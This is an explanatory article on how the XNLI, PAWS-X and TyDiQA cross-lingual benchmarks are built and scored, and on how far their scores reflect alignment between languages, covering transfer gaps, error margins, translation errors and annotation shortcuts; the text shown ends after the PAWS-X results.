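# XNLI, PAWS-X and TyDiQA: what three cross-lingual transfer benchmarks measure and how far their scores reflect alignment between languages

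## How a cross-lingual transfer score is produced

XNLI, PAWS-X and TyDiQA are sets of test questions that researchers use to find out whether a language model that has learned a task from English examples can do the same task in other languages. Labelled examples are plentiful in English but scarce in most of the world's several thousand languages, so this kind of transfer greatly reduces the annotation needed. Many researchers also read a high score as evidence that the model represents the same meaning in similar ways across languages.

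In XNLI the model takes a premise and a hypothesis and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In PAWS-X it predicts whether two sentences with nearly the same words are paraphrases. In the gold-passage version of TyDiQA it takes a question and a paragraph that contains the answer, and marks the answer in the paragraph.

### The encoder and its fine-tuning

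Most research on these benchmarks concerns multilingual encoders. A multilingual encoder is a neural network, pretrained on text in many languages, that turns each word or word piece into a vector (a list of numbers). The usual examples are mBERT, which Google trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages, and XLM-R from Facebook AI. To make XLM-R, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (*Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, 2019) collected more than two terabytes of web text in 100 languages, hid some of the words, and trained the network to predict them from the rest. The training text contained no sentences paired with their translations. All the languages share one vocabulary of 250,000 word pieces and one set of weights, and the larger version of XLM-R represents each piece with 1,024 numbers.

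A pretrained encoder cannot yet do XNLI or any other task. Researchers first add a prediction head, usually a single layer of weights that converts the encoder's output into a score for each label. These scores are then converted into probabilities. The next step is further training, called fine-tuning. For XNLI, the model is trained on 392,702 labelled English sentence pairs. After each batch, the training procedure adjusts the weights of the head, and normally those of the encoder too, to make the right label more probable. For TyDiQA, the head instead scores each word piece as a possible start or end of the answer. In both cases the head takes only vectors as input, so researchers can try it on a language in which it has had no labelled examples, though it may not work well there.

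Researchers still use encoders to study cross-lingual transfer, although these models are small by current standards. *Rethinking what Matters* (2025) compared fine-tuned XLM-R with two much larger generative models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, under the same settings. XLM-R scored much higher at labelling parts of speech across languages (62.0 against 38.8 and 49.1) but slightly lower on cross-lingual inference (54.6 against 56.5 and 55.0).

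### Zero-shot transfer and the two uses of translation

Three common methods use English training data to produce a score in another language, such as Turkish. They differ in the text the model receives at each stage.

| Method | Labelled text in training | Text in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot transfer | Original English | Turkish |
| Translate-train | English data, machine-translated into Turkish | Turkish |
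| Translate-test | Original English | Turkish test items, machine-translated into English |

Zero-shot transfer needs a multilingual model, while translate-test can use a purely English one. Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018) point out in *XNLI* that the translation methods have practical drawbacks. Translate-train, as they ran it, required maintaining one classifier per language, and translate-test requires running a translation system on every input. The choice of method also affects scores considerably. Hu, Ruder and colleagues (2020), in *XTREME*, measured mBERT's average accuracy on XNLI at 65.4% for zero-shot transfer and 74.6% for translate-train.

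Professional translators produced the non-English test items of XNLI and PAWS-X from English originals, so some of the Turkish in the table is translated text. Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020) observe in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* that the kind of text a model is trained on (original, human-translated or machine-translated) therefore tends to differ from the kind it is tested on.

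Scores described as "zero-shot" can also depend on labelled data in the target languages. Fine-tuning produces several saved versions of a model, and researchers have to choose one. For XLM-R, Conneau and colleagues chose the version by its accuracy on development data in all 15 XNLI languages, and acknowledged that this is "not fully zero-shot transfer". The method of choosing can change a score by as much as some published improvements. For an earlier 100-language model, choosing the best version for each language separately, instead of one version for all, raised the average accuracy from 70.7% to 71.3%.

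English is the source language mostly by convention. In *Revisiting the Primacy of English in Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer*, Turc, Lee and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned the multilingual models mBERT and mT5 on other languages and found that German and Russian often transferred better than English, even when the German or Russian training data was machine-translated from English.

### XTREME

Before 2020, research groups tested their models on different sets of tasks and languages. Hu and colleagues combined nine tasks covering 40 languages into one suite, XTREME. Under its protocol, researchers fine-tune a model on a task's English data, then test it in every language the task includes. The paper also asks them to tune hyperparameters on English data only.

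In the suite, XNLI has 15 languages with 5,010 test items each, and PAWS-X has seven languages with 2,000 items each. Both use accuracy, the percentage of right answers. TyDiQA's gold-passage version has nine languages, with 323 to 2,719 test questions each. It uses exact match, the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer, and F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words.

The protocol is still in use. *ModernELECTRA*, a November 2026 paper on compact encoders, reports all three benchmarks under it, but its TyDiQA score comes from a model fine-tuned on SQuAD, a large English question-answering dataset, whereas XTREME used TyDiQA's own 3,696 English training questions. Two TyDiQA scores can therefore both be labelled "zero-shot from English" even though the models were fine-tuned on very different amounts of data.

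### The transfer gap

The usual summary of how much a model loses on leaving English is the transfer gap. If s(en) is the English score and s(1) to s(k) are the scores in the k other languages, then

transfer gap = s(en) − [s(1) + s(2) + … + s(k)] / k

For example, XLM-R's accuracy on the English XNLI test set was 88.8%, according to results that Artetxe and colleagues listed in 2020. Newer models score higher. XLM-R's accuracy in the other 14 languages ranged from 84.2% for Spanish and 83.6% for French down to 72.0% for Swahili and 71.7% for Urdu. The mean of those 14 scores is 1,111.8 / 14 = 79.4%, so the gap between English and the other languages is 88.8 − 79.4 = 9.4 points. The average that papers report for XNLI usually includes English (here it was 80.1%), so subtracting it from the English score would understate the gap.

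Published gaps differ even for this one model. The figures in a later version of the XLM-R paper give a gap of 8.8 points, while Hu and colleagues reported 10.2 from their own fine-tuning. Part of the difference may come from how each group chose which version of the model to use, since one used development data in all the languages and the other only in English.

A small gap is not in itself a good result. Hu and colleagues describe a gap of zero as perfect transfer, but a model that guessed at random in every language would have a gap of about zero as well. They also warn against comparing languages where the test sets differ, as in TyDiQA, because the questions in one language may simply be easier. Turc and colleagues object that the formula takes no account of how hard the task is in the target language. Their alternative is a ratio:

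relative zero-shot ability = (score in language T after fine-tuning on English) / (score in T after fine-tuning on T)

For mBERT on XNLI, the ratio was 92% for German and 81% for Swahili. Computing it requires a training set in every target language. For XNLI those sets are machine translations, so a poor translation system lowers the denominator and inflates the ratio. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) leaves English out and uses the mean score over the other languages as its transfer score.

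### How large a difference has to be

A test set is a sample from all the questions that its makers could have written, and another sample would have given a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard way to estimate by how much. For an accuracy p on n independent items, the standard error is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

and the 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. At 80% accuracy on XNLI's 5,010 items the standard error is 0.57 points, so the margin is about 1.1 points either way. At 85% on the 2,000 items of PAWS-X it is about 1.6 points. TyDiQA's smallest test set, with 323 questions, is much less precise: an exact-match score of 45% has a margin of more than five points.

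The XNLI margin is somewhat too small because the items are not independent. Annotators wrote three hypotheses for each of 1,670 premises, which gives 5,010 items. If a model always got all three hypotheses for a premise right or all three wrong, the margin would be 1.9 points. The true margin is presumably between that and the original figure. Averaging over 14 languages also reduces the margin less than 70,140 separate items would, because the items are translations of the same 5,010. On MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages, Miller found that allowing for this kind of dependence raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

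When two models take the same test, the shared items can be put to use. Suppose both score around 80% on XNLI. Treating the scores as unrelated, the standard error of their difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which gives a margin of about 1.6 points. But items that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, and an item that both get right, or both get wrong, contributes nothing to the difference between them. The paired formula takes this into account through r, the correlation between the two models' results item by item:

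SE of the difference = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 · r · SE_A · SE_B )

With r = 0.5, the margin falls to 1.1 points. A lead of 1.3 points would then count as a real difference, whereas the unpaired calculation would attribute it to chance. The paired calculation requires r or each model's answer to each item, not just the total scores. Pairing also works for the transfer gap on XNLI and PAWS-X, because the items in each language are translations of the English ones. TyDiQA has different questions in each language, so its items can't be paired this way.

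Fine-tuning also introduces randomness. The head starts from random weights and the training examples arrive in random order, so the same recipe produces a slightly different model each time. For XLM-R's average XNLI accuracy under zero-shot transfer, Artetxe and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.2 points over five runs. *Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization* (2026) averages its XNLI and PAWS-X scores over ten runs. *ModernELECTRA* uses one run and reports an XTREME average of 67.8 for its multilingual model, against 67.3 for an older competitor. Readers can't tell from one run whether that 0.5-point difference would appear again in a second.

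### From scores to alignment

Cross-lingual alignment is the degree to which a model gives words or sentences with the same meaning in different languages similar vectors. Take "The shop is closed" and its Spanish translation, "La tienda está cerrada". In a well-aligned encoder the vectors of these two sentences lie close together, and the vector of "The dog is asleep" lies further off. (Researchers distinguish weak from strong alignment, depending on whether a translation has to be the nearest neighbour within its own language only or among the words of both.)

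The argument linking alignment to transfer goes back to the XNLI paper, in which Conneau and colleagues reasoned that if an English sentence and its translation have nearly the same vector, a classifier that has learned to label the English vector will also label the other correctly. Much of the later work reasons in the opposite direction, concluding from high scores that the model transfers well and that its representations must therefore be aligned. *Understanding Cross-Lingual Alignment*, a survey by Hämmerl, Libovický and Fraser (2024), lists zero-shot transfer among the standard measures of alignment, as "a proxy for how well-aligned the representations are". *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (October 2026) still reasons this way, suggesting that multilingual models do well on XNLI and PAWS-X because pretraining on many languages can give them a more language-neutral vector space.

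The reversed argument can fail even before alignment is considered, because a score may misstate how well a model transfers. A model can pick the right label by a shortcut, such as guessing entailment whenever the premise and hypothesis share many words. The test items may have been in its pretraining data. The average score also depends on which languages are included. Translation can instead make a score understate transfer. Artetxe and colleagues argue that the XNLI gap makes XLM-R look worse at transferring across languages than it is, because the English items are original text and all the others are translations.

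Real transfer may also have a cause other than alignment between languages. Besides multilingual models, *Beyond Clean Accuracy* tested BERT, an English model, and PIXEL, which processes text as images. PIXEL did worse than BERT on XNLI in English but beat it by 11.5 points in French. The paper's explanation is that BERT may break unfamiliar French words into pieces unlike those in its fine-tuning data, while PIXEL avoids this problem because it has no vocabulary.

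A classifier does not need to use the whole vector. Hämmerl and colleagues propose that transfer should succeed whenever the classifier can find some part of the vector space in which the features relevant to the task outweigh those that mark the language. Strong alignment would guarantee that such a part exists, but it can also exist without strong alignment, so two sentences could lie far apart overall and still get the same correct label. Increasing alignment also does not reliably improve transfer. In *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026) trained the smaller XLM-R to bring translations closer together and found that measures of alignment did not reliably indicate whether its task scores would rise or fall. Their tasks were part-of-speech tagging and sentence classification, so the finding applies to XNLI, PAWS-X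 and TyDiQA only by analogy.

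## XNLI: inference between translated sentence pairs

The task in XNLI is natural language inference. *XNLIeu* (Heredia, Etxaniz and colleagues, 2024), a Basque extension of the benchmark, illustrates the three labels with the premise "Yesterday I saw an octopus at the beach."

| Hypothesis | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| I was at the beach yesterday. | Entailment | It must be true if the premise is |
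| Yesterday I spent the whole day at home. | Contradiction | It cannot be true if the premise is |
| Octopi are my favourite animals. | Neutral | It may be true or false |

### MultiNLI, the English source

XNLI takes its training data and its method for making test data from MultiNLI, an English corpus. Williams, Nangia and Bowman drew MultiNLI's premises from ten kinds of American English, including telephone conversations, travel guides, government documents and fiction (*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, 2017). For each premise, a paid online worker wrote three hypotheses: one that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. Each hypothesis was labelled according to the instruction it was written to follow, so each label makes up about a third of the data.

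The 392,702 training pairs come from five of the ten sources. The other five, among them fundraising letters and the report of the 9/11 Commission, appear only in the development and test sets. For those sets, four more workers labelled each pair, and the majority of the five votes became the final label. Individual votes matched the final label 88.7% of the time, but all five agreed on only 58.2% of the pairs. They disagreed, for example, on the premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and the hypothesis "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy." Most chose neutral, but one chose entailment.

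### How XNLI was built

The MultiNLI test set was private, so Conneau and colleagues collected new English pairs by the same procedure. They took 250 premises from each of the ten sources, and workers from the MultiNLI pool wrote three hypotheses for each premise, for a total of 7,500 pairs. Four other workers then relabelled every pair. At least three of the five labels agreed for 93% of the pairs, compared with 98.2% of the checked pairs in MultiNLI. The researchers kept the pairs without a majority and marked them. The development set has 2,490 pairs and the test set has 5,010.

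Professional translators then put the sentences into 14 languages: Arabic, Bulgarian, Chinese, French, German, Greek, Hindi, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Thai, Turkish, Urdu and Vietnamese. They translated premises and hypotheses separately, to avoid adding context from the premise to the hypothesis. The researchers copied the labels from the English pairs.

Translation gives every language the same items, so a low score in Thai can't come from harder questions unless the translation made them harder. It also meant the researchers didn't have to train new writers in 14 languages, who might have understood the instructions differently. But the content remains American. Conneau and colleagues acknowledge that XNLI does not capture cultural differences, which earlier studies had found to cause most of the losses when researchers moved sentiment classifiers between languages. XNLI therefore tests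 whether a model applies English judgements correctly to translated English text, but not how well it would handle what Swahili speakers write for one another.

### Checks of the copied labels

Copying a label from an English sentence pair to its translation assumes that the relation between the sentences stays the same. Conneau and colleagues found a Chinese pair where it changed. In English, "upright" followed from "standing", so the label was entailment. The Chinese translation has "sitting upright", which contradicts the premise. They had to search hard for this example and took that as a sign that such cases are rare.

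The XNLI researchers also asked two bilingual annotators to relabel 100 development examples in English and 100 different ones in French. The annotators chose the English consensus label for 85% of the English examples and 83% of the French ones, and the researchers concluded that the translations had preserved the relations between paired sentences overall.

This is weak evidence for all 14 languages. With 100 examples per language, the two-point difference has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so translation could have made one in ten French labels wrong without the check detecting it. French is also a favourable case because it is close to English and has many translators.

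Later checks were less reassuring. In *Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning*, Agrawal, Fazili and Jyothi (2024) had native speakers relabel 200 random items in each of English, Hindi and Urdu. Ebrahimi, Mager and colleagues (2021) relabelled 450 development items in English, Spanish and Bribri, a language of Costa Rica, for *AmericasNLI*, which extends XNLI to ten Indigenous languages of the Americas.

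| Check | Items per language | Match in English | Match in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conneau and colleagues | 100 | 85% | French 83% |
| Ebrahimi and colleagues | 450 | 81.8% | Spanish 71.6%, Bribri 76.4% |
| Agrawal and colleagues | 200 | 90.5% | Hindi 66.5%, Urdu 60% |

The drops for Hindi and Urdu are 24 and 30.5 points, with margins of about eight points. In one faulty Urdu item, the English premise is "That was, that was a pretty scary day" and the hypothesis is "It was a relaxing day." The translator translated "pretty scary" using a word for "beautiful". The two sentences no longer conflict, but the label is still "contradiction", so a model that answers "neutral" is marked wrong.

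Some label mismatches don't come from translation. *skLEP* (2025), which introduces a Slovak benchmark, examines 26 machine-translated inference pairs whose new label differed from the original. It attributes 15 to annotator error, six to a wrong original label and only five to the translation. The *AmericasNLI* figures also look noisy. Bribri came out five points higher than Spanish, although the Bribri translator worked from the Spanish text and was unlikely to preserve the English relations better than the Spanish does.

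In the study by Agrawal and colleagues, too, the annotators may account for part of the drop. The two Urdu annotators agreed much less than the English ones did. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.37 for Urdu and 0.64 for English. But when annotators labeled 200 items that Google Translate had put into Hindi and Urdu, the match with the English labels rose to 80% for Hindi and 71% for Urdu. The professional translations must therefore account for some of the drop. It is unclear whether the rest of the drop in Urdu comes from Google Translate's errors or from the annotators.

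The evidence for Swahili is indirect. Agrawal and colleagues machine-translated the English test items into each language and back into English. XLM-R's accuracy on these back-translated items was higher than its best accuracy on the professional translations by 10.9 points for Swahili, 10.8 for Urdu, 2.9 for French and 2.0 for Spanish. Machine translations tend to be literal and may lose less than human ones when translated back into English, which would inflate all four figures. Still, the difference for Swahili is about as large as the one for Urdu, where the relabelling found many labels that no longer fit.

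Other groups have tried to repair or extend the data. *XNLI 2.0* (2023) lists mistranslations in the corpus and supplies new translations of the training, development and test sets. Better translation cannot fix every sentence, because some English sentences are fragments or lack context. In *Myanmar XNLI* (2025), 80 of about 10,000 translated sentences remained incomprehensible for this reason, even after experts revised them.

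### The 2018 baselines and the alignment loss

Conneau and colleagues published XNLI with several baseline models, which were older and simpler than XLM-R and turned each sentence into a single vector. BiLSTM-max processes a sentence in both directions and keeps the highest value in each dimension. X-CBOW averages the word vectors, so it ignores word order.

To transfer BiLSTM-max to other languages, the researchers trained an English encoder and a classifier on MultiNLI and then left both unchanged. They gave each of the other 14 languages its own encoder and trained it on sentence pairs, up to two million for some languages, to imitate the English encoder's vectors. The training minimised this alignment loss:

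L(x, y) = dist(x, y) − λ · [dist(x′, y) + dist(x, y′)]

Here x is the vector of an English sentence, y is the vector of its translation, x′ and y′ are the vectors of other sentences chosen at random, and dist is the straight-line distance. The loss falls as translations move closer together and unrelated sentences move apart. The weight λ was normally 0.25. X-CBOW used the same loss, but only its classifier, not its encoder, was trained on inference.

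The table gives accuracy in percent, with the transfer gap in the last column.

| Method | English | French | Swahili | Mean of 14 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-max, translate-test | 73.7 | 70.4 | 61.8 | 66.8 | 6.9 |
| BiLSTM-max, translate-train | 73.7 | 68.3 | 58.2 | 64.8 | 8.9 |
| BiLSTM-max, aligned encoders | 73.7 | 67.7 | 55.7 | 65.0 | 8.7 |
| X-CBOW, aligned encoders | 64.5 | 60.3 | 50.4 | 57.9 | 6.6 |

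X-CBOW is by far the weakest model and has the smallest gap. XLM-R, which scores 15 points higher than BiLSTM-max in English, has a gap of 9.4, slightly larger than that of the aligned BiLSTM encoders. The aligned encoders did badly on Swahili, perhaps partly because the researchers could find only 42,000 translated sentence pairs to train on.

Conneau and colleagues also tracked the alignment loss and accuracy during training for French, Arabic and Urdu. Accuracy rose as the loss fell, a correlation they describe as strong. The result supports the argument that alignment makes transfer possible, but the set-up made it nearly inevitable. The classifier had learned only from English vectors and never changed, so the French encoder could improve the score only by producing vectors that the classifier would treat like English ones. XLM-R's pretraining has no such loss, and the model processes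 the premise and hypothesis together instead of producing a separate vector for each, so the correlation does not establish that a high score from XLM-R reflects the same kind of alignment.

The researchers also tried a second loss, which required only that a sentence be closer to its translation than to unrelated sentences by a set margin. It gave very poor results. They attribute this to the loss not forcing translations close enough together for the shared classifier to treat them alike. A sentence's translation could therefore be its nearest neighbour and still lie on the other side of the boundary between two labels.

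### Shortcuts inherited from MultiNLI

A model can also choose the right label without comparing the meanings of the two sentences. For the premise "The mayor thanked only the architect," each rule below gives the right label for one hypothesis and the wrong label for another.

| Shortcut | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the premise; answer "neutral" if the hypothesis contains "because", "popular" or "many" | The mayor thanked the architect because the building was popular. (neutral) | The mayor thanked many people. (contradiction) |
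| Answer "contradiction" if the hypothesis contains a negation word | The mayor thanked nobody. (contradiction) | The mayor thanked nobody but the architect. (entailment) |
| Answer "entailment" if all the words of the hypothesis are in the premise | The mayor thanked the architect. (entailment) | The architect thanked the mayor. (neutral) |

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on MultiNLI hypotheses without their premises. It correctly labelled 53.9% of test items from the same sources as the training data and 52.3% of those from other sources. Always choosing the most common label gives about 35%. The workers who wrote the hypotheses probably fell into habits because they had to write many of them quickly. They used vague words such as "some" for entailment, added reasons or modifiers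 for neutral, and negated something for contradiction.

DIIN, a strong model of the time that used both sentences, scored 87.6% on the items the hypothesis-only classifier had got right and 64.1% on the rest. The drop suggests that DIIN relied on the same cues as the classifier. But DIIN must also have made some use of the premise, because 64.1% is nearly twice what guessing would give, and the hypothesis alone had misled the classifier on those items.

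Conneau and colleagues expected such cues to carry over to XNLI and accepted them as unavoidable. In *AmericasNLI*, the cues remained after translation from English to Spanish and then into Indigenous languages. When Ebrahimi and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-R on machine-translated training data, it averaged 44.2% from the hypothesis alone and 49.1% with both sentences, where chance is 33.3%. When fine-tuned only on English, it did no better than chance from the hypothesis alone. XLM-R was not pretrained on these languages and could not use the cues without training data in each language.

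In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues divided MultiNLI's sentence pairs into six groups, by label and by whether they contained "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Of the training pairs that contain one of these words, 76% are contradictions (11,158 of 14,671), according to *Modeling the Q-Diversity in a Min-max Play Game for Robust Optimization* (2023). When Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned the English model BERT on MultiNLI, it averaged 82.5% on the test set but only 65.7% on its worst group.

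The cue is strong but uncommon. Those 14,671 pairs are 7% of the 206,175 in that training set, so a model that used this rule and otherwise guessed at random would gain only about three points. Most of the 18-point advantage that Gururangan and colleagues measured must come from other cues, including "not", which is not one of the four words.

Translation preserves the negation cue. Conneau and colleagues found that in every XNLI language, a translation of "no", "not" or "never" is among the two words most indicative of contradiction. In the Basque version, Heredia and colleagues found that the word for "no" makes up 1.61% of the words in contradictions and 0.58% in entailments. They also asked Basque speakers to write 621 new pairs while avoiding such habits. In those pairs, the word was hardly more frequent in contradictions (0.45%) than in neutral hypotheses (0.37%). The pattern thus comes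 from how the workers wrote MultiNLI and XNLI, and a more careful procedure can largely remove it.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted the MultiNLI training pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. The label is entailment in 2,158 of these pairs and not entailment in 261. About half of the 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could handle those with a separate rule about negation and otherwise predict entailment from lexical overlap alone.

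McCoy and colleagues tested whether models had adopted the rule by generating English pairs for which it gives the wrong answer. BERT, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, misclassified every pair in which the subject and object were swapped, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Pairs with complete overlap are only 0.6% of the MultiNLI training data, so the strict rule can't raise an XNLI score by much. A looser tendency to answer "entailment" when many words match could have a larger effect.

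In Basque, too, Heredia and colleagues found that overlap with the premise was highest for entailed hypotheses. Artetxe and colleagues showed that translation can weaken this cue, because a translator who works on the two sentences separately may choose different words for the same thing. In *Analyzing the Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Transfer in Multilingual Language Models*, Rajaee and Monz (2024) report tests on mixed-language pairs. The results led them to suspect that models learn the overlap bias from English and apply it to other languages.

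To use the negation shortcut in Spanish after training in English, a model has to treat "nadie" like "nobody", which requires some alignment between the two languages, though only for a few words. The overlap shortcut requires no alignment, because both sentences in a standard XNLI item are in the same language. The model can match Spanish words with Spanish words even if their vectors are far from the English ones.

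Shortcuts may also help explain why XLM-R matched the copied labels more often than native speakers did in the study by Agrawal and colleagues. Fine-tuned on English, the model matched them for 74.0% of the Urdu test items and 77.2% of the Hindi ones, while native speakers who read samples of the same translations matched them 60% and 66.5% of the time. A mistranslation can change the relation between two sentences but leave a negation word or the word overlap intact, and a model that relies on such cues would still predict the English label. Training may also account for some of the difference. XLM-R was fine-tuned on nearly 393,000 examples of how MultiNLI's workers separated neutral from the other labels, while the native speakers had three short definitions, and most of their disagreements with each other were about that distinction.

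## PAWS-X: telling paraphrases from near-identical sentences

PAWS-X is a translation of part of the English dataset PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling). The sentences in every pair have nearly the same words whether or not they mean the same thing, so a model can't use word overlap to identify paraphrases. On XNLI, by contrast, a model can gain some accuracy by answering "entailment" whenever two sentences share most of their words.

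Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, give the example of "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York", which contain the same words but describe opposite journeys. "Flights to Florida from NYC" means the same as the first phrase despite its different word order. Earlier datasets had few pairs that would teach a model the difference. Quora Question Pairs, a collection of 400,000 question pairs from the website Quora, has only about 1,000 pairs with identical words in a different order, and 80% of those are paraphrases. A model trained on it can treat shared words as a sign of shared meaning and rarely be wrong.

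### Making the English pairs

Zhang and colleagues took sentences from Quora and Wikipedia and produced near-copies of them in two ways. The first was controlled word swapping:

1. A program tags each word with its part of speech and marks the names of people, places and organisations. The sequence of tags becomes a template. For the New York phrase, the template has two slots for places.
2. A search procedure fills the template from left to right with words from the same sentence, using each word once. "Florida" can go where "New York" was, but "flights" can't.
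3. A language model scores the results, and the best new sentence goes forward if it sounds nearly as natural as the original.

The condition in the third step is

LM(s′) ≥ LM(s) − 3.0

where s is the original, s′ is the new sentence and LM is the logarithm of the probability that the language model gives a sentence. If the logarithm is natural, the new sentence can be at most about 20 times less probable than the original. Only about 3% of the source sentences yielded a usable swap.

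Swapping usually changes the meaning, so the researchers also needed a source of paraphrases. They machine-translated sentences into German and back into English, taking five translations at each step, for up to 25 versions of a sentence. They kept versions with almost the same words as the original (a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the word counts) and made sure that many had a different word order. To measure the change in order, they matched each word with its counterpart in the other sentence and counted how many pairs of matches cross:

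inversion rate = crossed pairs of matches / all pairs of matches

Six matched words form 15 pairs, so if nine pairs cross, the rate is 0.6. In one typical result, "The team also toured in Australia in 1953" became "In 1953, the team also toured in Australia." Such pairs prevent a model from succeeding with the opposite rule, that a different word order always means a different meaning.

Annotators then read each swapped sentence without seeing the original and accepted, corrected or rejected it. Of 50,000 swapped Wikipedia sentences, they accepted 39,903, corrected 7,387 and rejected 2,710. Five raters then judged whether the two sentences in each pair were paraphrases, and the researchers used only pairs on which at least four agreed. For the swapped Wikipedia pairs, individual votes matched the majority 94.7% of the time, more often than in MultiNLI, where raters chose between three labels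 instead of two.

The raters found that 88% of the swapped Wikipedia pairs were not paraphrases and that 95% of the back-translated pairs were. If the dataset had contained only these two kinds of pair, a model could often have guessed the label by checking whether the two sentences used identical words. The researchers reduced this risk by also pairing the swapped version of a sentence with the back-translated version of the same sentence. They labelled the new pair a paraphrase if both versions meant the same as the original, and not a paraphrase if only one did. If neither did, they left the pair out because its label was unknown.

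The Wikipedia part of PAWS has 65,401 pairs, of which 44.2% are paraphrases. The training set has 49,401 pairs, and the development and test sets have 8,000 each. The Quora part has 12,665 pairs, of which 31.3% are paraphrases.

### Why earlier models scored below 40%

Zhang and colleagues trained six models on Quora Question Pairs. All six scored above 83% on the Quora test set and below 40% on the Quora part of PAWS. The researchers then added 11,988 PAWS pairs to the training data. The table gives accuracy on PAWS before and after this addition.

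| Model | Uses wider context within a sentence | Compares words between sentences | Quora training only | With PAWS pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | No | No | 29.0 | 30.0 |
| BiLSTM | Yes | No | 34.8 | 57.6 |
| ESIM | Yes | No | 38.9 | 66.5 |
| DecAtt | No | Yes | 33.3 | 67.4 |
| DIIN | Yes | Yes | 32.8 | 83.8 |
| BERT | Yes | Yes | 33.5 | 85.0 |

Scores this low on a yes-or-no task mean the models were systematically wrong. A model that always answered "paraphrase" would score about 31% here, and the Quora-trained models behaved much like that. Always answering "not a paraphrase" would score about 69%, so only DIIN and BERT clearly learned the task from the added pairs. BERT also kept its 90.5% accuracy on the original Quora test set, so it could handle both kinds of data once it had suitable examples.

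The Wikipedia part tests more directly whether word order matters. DecAtt, which ignores order, scored 57.1%, little more than the score of about 56% for always answering "not a paraphrase". When the researchers gave it word vectors from a BiLSTM, which reads words in sequence, its score rose to 68.6%.

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, removed all information about word positions from RoBERTa, an English encoder similar to BERT. The resulting model scored 57.2% on the Wikipedia part of PAWS, compared with 94.5% for the normal version. On MultiNLI it still reached about 63%, far above the score for always choosing the most common label. Knowing only which words appear therefore helps a model considerably on MultiNLI but hardly at all on PAWS.

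In another version, Sinha and colleagues kept the position information but shuffled the words of every sentence in the pretraining text. After fine-tuning on normal PAWS pairs, this model scored 89.7%, only about five points below the model pretrained on unshuffled text. It must have learned most of what it needed about English word order from the fine-tuning pairs. If multilingual encoders learn the task in a similar way, zero-shot transfer on PAWS-X depends heavily on whether what they learn from English sentences also applies to languages with other word orders.

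### Translating the pairs

In *PAWS-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) translated PAWS into French, Spanish, German, Chinese, Japanese and Korean rather than repeating the swapping procedure in each language, which would have required good taggers and name recognisers for all six. Translation also gave every language the same items, as in XNLI.

The researchers randomly sampled 4,000 pairs from the development set of the Wikipedia part and split them evenly into development and test sets. For each language, 10 to 20 professional translators, all native speakers, translated the sentences. As in XNLI, they saw each sentence alone. A second worker checked a random subset, and the delivered text had a word-level error rate below 5%. The researchers copied the paraphrase labels from English and checked the translations of ten pairs per language themselves. The makers of XNLI had bilingual annotators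 relabel translated French pairs, but the PAWS-X researchers report no such step.

The translators could skip a sentence that was incomplete or ambiguous, such as "It said that Easipower was". This removed fewer than 2% of the pairs on average and left 11,815 for development and 11,844 for testing, or 23,659 in total. The paper also gives the total as 23,459, which does not match the sizes of the two sets. For training, the researchers machine-translated the 49,401 English training pairs into each language. Zhang and Yang (2019), in *Releasing PAWS and PAWS-X*, count 296,406 translated training pairs in total.

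The published files don't quite match these counts. Hugging Face's *PAWS-X* dataset card lists 2,000 test items in every language, while the paper reports 1,946 translated items for Japanese, so scores from the full files may include a few items that the researchers meant to exclude. According to the card, the same first sentence can also appear in both the development and the test set, though never in the same pair. Pairs within the test set can share sentences too, because of how PAWS combines swapped and back-translated versions. As with XNLI, the usual margin of error is therefore probably somewhat too small.

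In the test set, 45.4% of pairs are paraphrases (44.0% in the development set). Always answering "not a paraphrase" therefore scores 54.6%, which is the baseline for judging a model's accuracy.

### The first scores

Yang and colleagues tested a bag-of-words model, ESIM and mBERT. Besides the usual three methods, they fine-tuned mBERT on the English pairs and all six machine translations together, which they called "merged" training. The table gives accuracy in percent.

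| Model and method | English | Mean of the other six | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words, translate-train | 55.8 | 52.7 | 3.1 |
| Bag of words, translate-test | 55.8 | 55.2 | 0.6 |
| ESIM, translate-train | 67.2 | 61.7 | 5.5 |
| ESIM, translate-test | 67.2 | 63.9 | 3.3 |
| mBERT, zero-shot | 93.5 | 78.6 | 14.9 |
| mBERT, translate-test | 93.5 | 82.3 | 11.2 |
| mBERT, translate-train | 93.5 | 84.2 | 9.3 |
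| mBERT, merged | 93.8 | 87.2 | 6.6 |

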